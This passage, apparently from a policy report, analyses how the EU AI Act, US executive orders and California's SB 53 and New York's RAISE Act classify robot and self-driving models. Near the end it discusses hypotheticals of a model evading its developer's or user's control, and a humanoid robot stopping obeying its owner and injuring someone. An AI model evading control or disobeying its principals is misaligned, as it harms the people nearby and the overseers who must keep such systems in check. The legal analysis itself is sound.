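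The Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider, which suggests that lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind. But if ESM3 isn't general-purpose, the Commission can't designate it. Nor could it designate a driving network that isn't general-purpose, even if the network were highly autonomous and installed in ten million cars.

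Robot and driving models rely heavily on other models, so the rules for counting compute also matter. Under the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights has to include the compute that produced them. It also has to include the compute it spends generating training data that isn't public, even if it discards the data. A carmaker that uses a world model to generate crash scenes would count the compute for generating the scenes, but not for training the world model.

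A similar exclusion applies to distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the small one's total. This makes little difference for driving at the moment, because a network that only drives isn't general-purpose, but it could affect whether a robot model that can talk passes 10^25 FLOP.

### When retraining makes a new model

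The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives it its general abilities. It treats anything the same developer does to the model afterwards as further work on the same model, even if the result is sold under a new name. The Commission explains that developers change their models constantly and that it is hard, for now, to draw a good line between a new version and a new model.

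Google based Gemini Robotics ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the Commission would probably treat the two as one model. If Flash has systemic risk, Google has to assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, including its use as a robot's planner. Treating versions as one model can also delay compliance, because developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A robot version released today could get the later deadline if it comes from an old enough pre-training run.

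Another company that retrains the model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats retraining that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

OpenVLA turned Meta's language model Llama 2 into one that controls a robot arm. The robot training used only about 12 per cent as much compute as Meta's training of Llama 2, so by this measure it didn't change the model significantly. To cross the threshold, OpenVLA's developers would have had to run their 64 chips for about 40 days instead of 14.

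Newer base models make the threshold harder to reach. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat companies that retrain small and large models equally, since the same retraining takes more compute on a larger model. That works if base models differ only in size, but they also differ in how much data their developers used. A company that adjusts all of a model's parameters reaches one third when it trains on a third as many tokens as the original developer. That is about 0.7 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 12 trillion for Qwen3, which Alibaba reported training on 36 trillion. A robot company that switched from Llama 2 to a smaller but newer base model would be much further from the threshold, even if it taught the robot the same things.

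Companies that can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used must instead use a third of the legal thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. The second figure is over 300 times the compute OpenVLA's developers used for robot training. The European Commission expects outside companies to take on these duties only in exceptional circumstances, and this is likely to be true for robots.

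Compute may be a poor measure of this kind of change, as the driving scores of NVIDIA's retrained Qwen3-VL suggested. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing a model's abilities or its individual answers before and after modification. Such a comparison between Llama 2 and OpenVLA would probably find two very different models. The guidelines leave some room for this argument, since the test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third compute threshold is only an indication of that.

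### The five test models

These verdicts assume that each developer supplies its model in the EU, and they leave aside the Act's special treatment of vehicles and machines.

| Test model | General-purpose? | Above 10^25 FLOP? | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Yes, as part of Gemini | Plausibly | Clear for the planning model, interpretation for the action models |
| OpenVLA | No | No | Fairly settled |
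| Tesla Full Self-Driving 15 | No | Very unlikely | Fairly settled, on what is public |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Probably not | Very unlikely | Interpretation |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Yes | Probably, by a small margin | First answer clear, second depends on NVIDIA's records |

Google's planning model is clearly general-purpose, because it produces text and must have been trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP. The action models are general-purpose only because of the lifecycle rule. The small one that runs on the robot outputs only movements, and if another company had made it from Gemma, it would probably fall outside the definition, as OpenVLA does. Because Google trained both, it counts as a version of Gemma. Google could argue that this version is no longer general and should be excluded under the residual test. The guidelines don't address whether one version of a model can be excluded while the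 others remain covered.

OpenVLA has no language output, and its skills with a robot arm are modest compared with those of the imaginary household robot. Its developers also stayed well below the one-third threshold. Any duties would therefore fall on Meta, but Meta may have none, since this version of Llama 2 is slightly below 10^23 FLOP. The residual test could well cover the model anyway, because it is an ordinary language model.

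Tesla's driving network probably meets the compute condition. But as far as anyone outside the company knows, it has no language output and can only drive, so it falls outside the definition. The model that draws the street scene on the driver's screen generates video from what the car sees, not from text. XPENG's driving network falls outside the definition for the same reasons. The conclusion for either company would be less certain if it used a single trained network for both its cars and its humanoid robots, because that network would do more than drive.

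Cosmos 3 Super generates text and turns text into video, and its training used at least forty times the compute that the criterion requires. By the estimates in the previous section, NVIDIA's own training used between 55 and 90 per cent as much compute as the base model's, so the one-third rule makes NVIDIA responsible for the resulting model. The base model's compute also counts because NVIDIA started from its weights, which probably brings the total just past the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission allows developers an error of 30 per cent in their own estimates, so NVIDIA's figure could fall on either side of the threshold.

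Developers of open-source models don't have to supply most of the usual documentation unless the model has systemic risk, so a total above the threshold could end the exemption for this model. NVIDIA would have a reasonable case against the classification, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models at the time. Several models have now used ten times as much compute.

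Alpamayo is the hardest of the five to classify. It appears to meet the criterion. It generates language when it writes out its reasoning, and it passes 10^23 FLOP if it and its base model were trained on more than about 1.7 trillion tokens in total, which is less than Meta used for Llama 2. But its text explains driving decisions, much as the song generator's text consists of lyrics, and the Commission considers the song generator too narrow. The same reasoning should exclude Alpamayo unless its language component can still perform the general tasks of the model it came from. If NVIDIA built Alpamayo on its own general-purpose model, it would instead count as a version of that model under the lifecycle rule.

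## The EU exemption for vehicles and machines

Besides general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates *high-risk* AI systems, including many inside products such as toys, medical devices and cars. For cars and most robots, however, nearly all of the high-risk duties don't apply, and the EU leaves AI requirements to vehicle and machinery law. This exemption covers only the duties on high-risk systems, so the duties on a general-purpose model very probably still apply when a company puts the model in a car or robot.

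### Sections A and B

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a *safety component* of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Annex I has two sections, and high-risk systems face very different rules under each. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. Makers of high-risk systems in these products must meet the Act's own requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as risk management, good training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Section B includes the laws on motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, and Article 2(2) removes almost all of these requirements for systems in those products.

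The current wording of Article 2(2) comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under it, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply" to high-risk AI systems in Section B products. Article 6(1) is the test for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 60a lets member states permit trials in real conditions, such as on public roads. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other laws or deal with transition periods and reviews. (Three articles on supervised test environments can also apply, but only once product law has taken over the Act's requirements.) None of these articles contains a safety requirement that a car has to meet.

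A driving system can therefore be classed as high-risk without any of the high-risk duties applying to it. The European Commission is correct to name autonomous vehicles as a possible example of high-risk AI, but the label has little direct effect. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *EU AI Act News* (2026), describes the division as a deliberate judgment that some product laws need a more tailored approach.

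Section B of the European Union's *Annex I* has included vehicles since the original 2024 version, which lists the type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, as point 18 and a law on general vehicle safety, Regulation 2019/2144, as point 19. Machinery law was point 1 of Section A until the Omnibus moved it to Section B as point 21. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers said they moved it because machinery law and the AI Act might overlap and because the rules for machines with AI needed simplifying.

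Most robots, including factory arms and presumably humanoids, count as machinery. But toy law covers robots sold as toys, and medical device law covers surgical robots. Both laws are still in Section A. The Act's own requirements could therefore apply directly to a talking toy but not to a humanoid, even if the humanoid is strong enough to lift an adult.

Almost every new car and robot also contains radio equipment, and radio law is in Section A. Before the Omnibus, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs warned in *AI Act and the Auto Sector* that a vehicle part could therefore come under the full high-risk rules if radio law required an outside body to assess it. Under the Omnibus, an outside assessment no longer counts if it is required only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

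### What machinery and vehicle law must add

The EU is supposed to add AI requirements to its product laws, but it has committed to this much more firmly for machines than for vehicles.

For machinery, the Commission has to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under powers in an existing law. They must reflect the relevant requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also apply by 2 August 2028, the day high-risk duties begin for Section A products, so machinery should not get its rules later than those products do. Because the European Parliament and the Council have at least two months to object, the Commission needs to adopt the acts by early June of that year. If it is late, nothing in the Omnibus moves machinery back to Section A.

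The wording for vehicles is weaker. According to the European Commission's *Article 107* page, the Act amends type-approval law so that the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain new acts on AI safety components in vehicles. Its *Article 109* page gives the same wording for the law on general vehicle safety. Neither article obliges the Commission to adopt any such act. If it does, it has to consider the requirements but could presumably depart from them for a good reason, whereas the machinery rules have to reflect them. The wording also applies only to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which don't include quality management or incident reporting.

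There is also no deadline for writing these rules. Both articles have applied since 27 July 2026, but they have no effect until the Commission next writes rules of this kind. In recital 27 of the Omnibus, EU lawmakers expected the laws in Section B to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". The closest thing to a deadline is a general review of the AI Act, which Squire Patton Boggs note is due by 2028 and every four years after that, but a review need not produce any vehicle rules.

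Squire Patton Boggs nevertheless thinks vehicle law will very likely match the Act's requirements eventually. That is plausible, since the Commission writes both the detailed vehicle rules and the guidance on the AI Act. But the process has no timetable, and in March 2025 another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), reported that no drafts of AI rules for vehicles were available yet.

Both mandates apply only to high-risk AI. This makes little difference for cars, because an authority has to approve every vehicle type before sale. Machinery law, however, requires outside assessment only for certain categories of machine. A robot outside those categories isn't high-risk under Article 6(1), so neither the new machinery requirements nor the Act's own would cover its AI.

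For some machines, the law lets the manufacturer do the assessment itself if it follows official standards. Choosing this lighter procedure doesn't by itself take the machine's AI out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The exemption also removes a duty that would help companies building on someone else's model. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 25(4), which requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs. Article 25 doesn't apply to Section B products, and the machinery rules don't have to reflect it. A warehouse company that retrains a laboratory's model to move robot arms would therefore have to negotiate for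 this help. If the model is general-purpose, the company should at least get the standard documentation that the Act requires for anyone building on it, unless the open-source exemption applies.

### Which AI counts as a safety component

A component still qualifies as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The Omnibus adds that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks, and the company that provides the system decides that purpose. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, performance or automation. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

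The new definition is narrower, as Mayer Brown says, but it changes little for networks that steer cars or move heavy robots. Under the European Commission's draft, lane assistance can be a safety component even if the carmaker intends it only to make driving more pleasant, because a fault could steer the car into a collision. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a network that does all the driving. The draft also gives an example of a safety function in robotics, a camera system that detects a person near a robot and stops or slows the machine.

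Small household robots are harder to classify because the definition includes danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A light tidying robot that could break a vase but couldn't hurt anyone seems to fit the definition, since its failure would endanger property. Its maker could still argue that the AI is there only for convenience and that Article 6(1b) doesn't bring it back into scope. The Commission's draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and doesn't address this difference between the two provisions.

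A world model used only in development is probably not a safety component, because it isn't a component of the car or robot. The high-risk requirements could still affect its use indirectly, because they include quality criteria for training data. Once machinery law reflects those criteria, a robot maker may have to check the artificial video it used to train a high-risk system. For vehicles, the Commission only has to take those criteria into account.

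### Later dates and designs already on sale

High-risk duties for AI in products were due to start in August 2027. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Until then, whether a product is in Section A or Section B makes little practical difference, because the duties that Section B products are exempt from don't yet apply to Section A products either.

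Designs already on sale also get a grace period. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the starting date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a surgical robot in July 2028 and sell the same design for years. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the robot's AI model through a software update would be a significant change, which is an awkward omission for products whose behaviour depends mostly on that model.

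The grace period applies to duties under the AI Act itself. The new requirements for a humanoid or factory arm will come from machinery law, so the Commission will have to settle in its delegated acts whether older designs get similar protection.

The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). So for the next two years, the model duties are the main part of the Act that could require a developer to assess the dangers of AI in a robot, if they still apply once the model is inside one.

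### Do the model's duties survive inside a car or robot?

A company might build one general-purpose model to drive its cars and answer passengers' questions. The driving system would be high-risk and the car would be in Section B, so the company might argue that Article 2(2) exempts the model along with the rest of the system.

The wording of Article 2(2) weighs against applying the exemption to models. The exemption covers high-risk AI systems, and the Act treats a model as part of a system, not a system itself. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and sells the system, the model counts as being on the market, and the duties for models continue to apply "in addition to those for AI systems".

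The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models apply this rule to several kinds of supply chain. If a laboratory supplies its model to a robot maker in the EU, the laboratory is responsible for the model and the robot maker for the system. If the robot maker is outside the EU, the model reaches the EU market when the robot does, and the laboratory is still responsible for the model. But if the laboratory has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU and the robot maker brings the robot to the EU market anyway, the robot maker becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties instead. A small manufacturer could then be responsible for assessing a very large model that it didn't train and might not be able to inspect. The Commission doesn't make an exception for cars or machines in any of these cases.

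The company's best reply is probably based on recital 42 of the Omnibus, which explains why machinery moved to Section B. EU lawmakers wrote there that the AI Act should apply "to those machines" only through the provisions in Article 2(2). A machine includes everything inside it, so on this reading the model would be exempt too. Article 2(2) also provides that "only" the articles it lists apply, and the articles on general-purpose models aren't among them.

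This reply is weak because the recital refers back to Article 2(2), which is about high-risk systems, and a recital can't extend an exemption beyond the article it explains. Recital 31 of the same Omnibus is also evidence against it. There, the lawmakers confirmed that the Commission has exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models and listed exceptions to a separate power over systems, but they made no exception for models inside machines or vehicles.

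The broad reading would also mean less oversight of models in more dangerous roles, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted. Article 2(2) applies only to high-risk systems, so the duties attached to a model would no longer apply if it drove the car, but would still apply if it only chose the music.

Lawyers who advise carmakers don't seem to rely on the broad reading either. In 2025 Taylor Wessing wrote that the Act "won't apply directly" to many AI systems in vehicles, but noted in the same article that it covers general-purpose models. In August 2026, the firm's *GPAI Obligations Under the EU AI Act* advised car companies that use, integrate, fine-tune or develop broadly capable models to check their position promptly, because enforcement had begun.

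The duties therefore very probably still apply, although the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this. The question matters most for a company that develops a general-purpose model and supplies it only inside its own cars or robots. If a model is also available as a chatbot or a download, its developer has duties because of those uses anyway.

### Who supervises the model and the machine

The authority that supervises the model usually won't supervise the machine, even where the duties for the model still apply. The Omnibus rewrote Article 75(1) to give the AI Office exclusive responsibility for some AI systems as well as for models. It supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office can examine the two together, inspect the company's premises and have the chatbot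 withdrawn from the market.

Systems related to products under Annex I are an exception, whether the product is in Section A or Section B. Lawmakers made this exception because other authorities already supervise these sectors. If Google sold a humanoid robot running on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise Gemini and national machinery authorities would supervise the robot, even though Google made both.

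This arrangement makes sense for many faults, since an office that specialises in AI models has no particular expertise in motors or grippers. It works less well when the cause of an accident is unclear. Suppose a humanoid misunderstands an instruction and injures someone. Once the new machinery rules apply, the manufacturer should have to report the accident to a national authority if the robot's AI is high-risk. The AI Office could ask Google for information about the model or evaluate it, but it couldn't use its new powers over systems to examine the robot. Google itself would have to report to the AI Office only if the model had systemic risk and the accident counted as a serious incident involving the model.

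### The five test models

The table assumes that the model duties survive and that each developer supplies its model in the EU.

| Test model | Product law | AI requirements for the product | Duties on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Machinery, Section B | Through machinery law by August 2028, if the robot's AI is high-risk | Yes, on Google |
| OpenVLA | Machinery, Section B, once it is in a robot | The same | None on its developers |
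| Tesla Full Self-Driving 15 | Vehicles, Section B | Through vehicle law, with no deadline | None |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Vehicles, Section B, once it is in a car | The same | Probably none |
| Cosmos 3 Super | None, as it isn't part of a product | None directly | Yes, on NVIDIA |

Tesla's driving network is outside both parts of the Act, and this is fairly settled. The network isn't general-purpose, so the duties for general-purpose models don't apply. The system around it is in a vehicle, so the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Delivering new versions as software updates doesn't change this, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat an update like any other AI system. Any AI requirements for the network have to come from vehicle law.

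Google's duties for Gemini Robotics don't depend on who builds the robot. A robot maker that buys the model is responsible for the machine, while Google remains responsible for the model, including any systemic risk. For the action models, this assumes they count as versions of Gemini or Gemma.

OpenVLA's developers have no duties under either part unless they sell a robot themselves. A company that puts OpenVLA in a robot arm would be responsible for the arm under machinery law. The AI in the arm would have to meet the new requirements only if it counted as high-risk.

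If Alpamayo turned out to be a version of a general-purpose NVIDIA model, NVIDIA would have the duties of a model provider even if every copy were in a car. The carmaker would still have to get the vehicle approved.

Article 2(2) is irrelevant to Cosmos 3 Super because anyone can download the model, which puts it on the market without being in a product. The European Commission's exception for models in purely internal, non-essential use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A carmaker's private world model could therefore be subject to the strictest duties if it were general-purpose and capable enough.

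XPENG may come closest to testing whether the duties on models still apply when Article 2(2) exempts the machines they run in. If it ever used one general-purpose network for its cars and humanoid robots, both of which are in Section B, it might supply that model only inside its own machines. It would then have more reason than Google or NVIDIA to argue that the exemption covers the model too.

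## How US orders and state laws define frontier models

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. Its definitions of frontier AI come from presidential orders, which a later president can revoke, and from state laws, mainly those of California and New York. None of the published definitions exempts vehicles or machines, but very few robot or driving models meet them. The threshold in the state laws is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the federal government now identifies frontier models by how well they can hack.

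### Executive Order 14110 and its separate threshold for biology

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the model did in safety tests. The think tank CNAS (2023) reproduced the definition, which has five parts:

- training on broad data
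- general use of self-supervision
- at least tens of billions of parameters
- usefulness across a wide range of contexts
- high performance, or the potential for it after easy changes, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health

The order gave help with weapons and cyberattacks only as examples of such tasks, so physical danger from a robot could in principle have counted too. The parameter minimum was a bigger obstacle. Most robot models are far below it. Even Alpamayo, with 10 billion parameters, and Tesla's network, reportedly the same size, fall short of "tens of billions" on a natural reading. Of the test models with a published size, only Cosmos 3 Super was clearly large enough.

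In practice, the reporting duty depended on compute. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required reports on "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this included a network that can only drive. A carmaker could have argued that the duty applied only to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. Nobody had to settle the question, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, came out a month later.

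The interim threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model that probably falls outside the EU's definition, took about 10^24 operations to train, so it would have exceeded this threshold about tenfold. A government can therefore set a much lower threshold for one field if it thinks small models there could be dangerous, without having to show that those models are general.

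The same wording would work badly for robots. Most of the compute behind OpenVLA went into training its base model on text, so a rule for models trained "primarily" on robot data would miss it and probably most other vision-language-action models. The rule might well cover a driving network trained mainly on recordings from cars.

### Executive Order 14409: a frontier model is one that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded by signing *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. The order takes a different approach to defining frontier models. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are "covered frontier models".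 The text in the Federal Register doesn't mention parameters, training compute or generality.

A developer can't opt out of this decision and may not hear about it, since the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objecting to "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

The order attaches no compulsory duties to the designation. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The order also states that it doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. Of the usual duties in frontier oversight, it covers only government access, which it makes voluntary.

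A model that outputs only movements would almost certainly not qualify. In tests of hacking ability, a model normally has to produce code or commands to find flaws in software or break into a practice network. A model that can only produce joint positions would fail every task, even if its weights still held everything its base model had learned about software. The NSA could retrain the model to write text again before testing it, which would better measure what a thief could do with the weights, but the order doesn't require this.

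Physical abilities don't count either, so being able to dismantle an electrical substation by hand wouldn't raise a humanoid robot's score on the benchmark. The benchmark measures how well a model attacks computers, so it also wouldn't help to identify robots that hackers could take over.

The answer is less clear for a robot model built on a base model that can hack. If the robot version still writes text, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 does, the NSA can test it like any other model. If it only outputs movements, the NSA could still have designated the base model, but the order doesn't specify whether that designation also covers a modified version.

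This omission matters most when a robot carries a closed, highly capable model on board, because someone could copy the weights more easily from the robot than from a guarded data centre. It matters much less for Google's on-robot model, because anyone who wanted the hacking capabilities of its base model, Gemma, could download it.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the administration presented it to companies the next day. The administration didn't publish the text, so outsiders know its contents only from people at the meetings.

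According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them later. For now, the framework doesn't cover Cosmos 3 Super or OpenVLA, however capable they are, because anyone can download them.

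The framework carries out an order about cyber capability, so officials probably intend its definition to cover the leading language models. As reported, though, the definition could also cover closed robot models that the order does not. The world's best humanoid controller is state of the art at its task, and a model that coordinates drones has obvious national security risks, so either might meet the definition even if it couldn't hack at all.

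The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models as "highly capable general-purpose" ones. Under that description, a robot model would be in much the same position as in the EU. But neither the order nor the accounts of the framework include a requirement that covered models be general-purpose.

In September, a second Axios article, also headed *Scoop* (2026), reported that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and that the White House hadn't let people at the August meeting photograph or scan the document. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were at the meeting and can at least rely on their memory of the text, but a robot company that wasn't there can't check whether its model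 is covered.

### Export controls and "de facto licensing"

Events in June 2026 suggest that the government can hold back a model without any definition of a frontier model. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by cutting off every customer. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group instead of the public. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

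The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reaches a similar conclusion. Both are right that the government's requests carry more weight now that it has shown what it can do to a company. But these cases involved two companies and models with notable hacking skills. The cases aren't evidence that a robot or driving model needs permission, and the designation process wasn't finished at the time.

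The legal basis for the June ban was also shaky. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit for models that stay on the developer's servers, partly because the outputs that foreign users might see don't exist yet. It adds that the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. The first objection would be weaker for a robot with its model on board, because exporting the robot also exports the weights. The government might therefore find it easier to restrict a humanoid than a chatbot, but it would be restricting a single product rather than applying a definition of frontier AI.

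### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, and the two laws now define frontier models the same way.

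SB 53 defines an AI model partly by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) puts it. Movements clearly qualify, so a robot model passes this first step easily. To be a *foundation model*, it must then meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set
- its developer designed it for "generality of output"
- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks

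"Generality of output" is ambiguous in much the same way as "tasks" is in the EU. It could refer to the form of the output or to what the output achieves. A robot model's movements are narrow in form, but on the second reading the range of chores they accomplish would count. SB 53 refers to physical effects and doesn't list text or images, so it leaves more room for the second reading than the European Commission's guidelines do.

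California's definition also uses the word "designed", so it depends on what the developer intended, whereas the EU's depends on whether a model displays generality. A driving network that turned out to be good at steering forklifts would still fit California's definition poorly if its developer had meant it only for cars. The developer decides whether its model fits, at least at first, and its own plans and marketing would be the obvious evidence for challenging that decision.

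A foundation model counts as a *frontier model* if its training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. For now, this threshold means that the argument about generality has no practical effect for most robots. Including their base models, Cosmos 3 Super took about an eighth of that compute and OpenVLA less than a thousandth. XPENG would probably have to put its whole AI training budget into a single run for more than three months to reach the threshold.

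The compute total includes the original training run and any later training "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This leaves unclear whether a robot company must count the compute used to train a base model that it bought or downloaded. But a frontier *developer* must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only build on other people's models aren't frontier developers. On that reading, a company that turned a frontier laboratory's largest model into a robot controller would have no duties of its own under either law, however much it changed the model's behavior. Under EU rules, the company could still count as a provider if the retraining was large enough.

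A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents. A *large* frontier developer, with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess its models for those risks and summarise the results. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, and affiliates' revenue counts. If Tesla trained a frontier model, its car sales alone would make it a large frontier developer. A humanoid start-up with billions from investors but few sales would have only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

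A developer must publish a report when it makes the model available to a third party. A company that sells robots with a frontier model inside presumably does this. A robotaxi operator that owns all its cars could argue that it doesn't, because its passengers use the car rather than the model. If it were a large developer, it would still have to assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of the model.

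New York adds a few requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a robot working there could bring an out-of-state developer's model under the law.

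From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, which could change the threshold. The legislature also noted in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### Could a robot's actions be a "catastrophic risk"?

Robots and self-driving cars could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, though only in unusual circumstances. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that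 amounts to a cyberattack or certain crimes.

SB 53 covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Murder and assault are mostly physical acts, and a robot is better equipped for them than a chatbot. The law therefore covers robot violence more directly than the federal order does, even if the legislature wasn't thinking mainly of robots.

SB 53's conditions rule out most of the accidents people worry about with robots and cars. A human driver who kills someone through carelessness has usually committed manslaughter at most, which isn't on the law's list of crimes. If a driving network mistook a crowd for an empty road, the result would look more like carelessness than murder. The distinction is hard to apply to a model, because murder and assault depend on a person's state of mind and SB 53 doesn't specify what would replace it.

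Human oversight is another limit. A Level 2 car would seem to have meaningful oversight even if the driver was looking at a phone. A robotaxi or an unattended humanoid more plausibly lacks it. If an attacker directed a group of robots to commit violence, the developer could argue that the robots had human oversight because the attacker was in charge. The robots might still have evaded the control of their rightful user.

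A single household robot is unlikely to injure more than 50 people. A faulty update could make thousands of robots dangerous on the same day, but SB 53 doesn't define "a single incident", so a developer might argue that each robot's failure was a separate incident. A regulator would have good grounds to argue that the failures were one incident, because they had the same cause and happened almost at once.

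SB 53's incident-reporting rules have a much lower threshold. A *critical safety incident* includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. If a humanoid running on a frontier model stopped obeying its owner and broke one person's arm, the model's developer would probably have to report it. The robot's manufacturer wouldn't have to unless it was also a frontier developer. The law doesn't define "loss of control", however, so a developer might treat the injury as an ordinary malfunction.

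Under both laws, harm doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the frontier model acted in combination with other software and didn't materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a large planning model tells a robot to clear a table, and a small action model swings the robot's arm into a child. The planner's developer could argue that the action model caused the harm, and the action model might not be a frontier model under either law. That defence would fail if the planner had told the robot to hit the child.

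### Federal pre-emption and robotics policy

President Trump has pressed for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. He signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he complained of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Six months later, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were regulating AI increasingly often.

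Congress could override these laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee the same day. Neither the draft nor the bill displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

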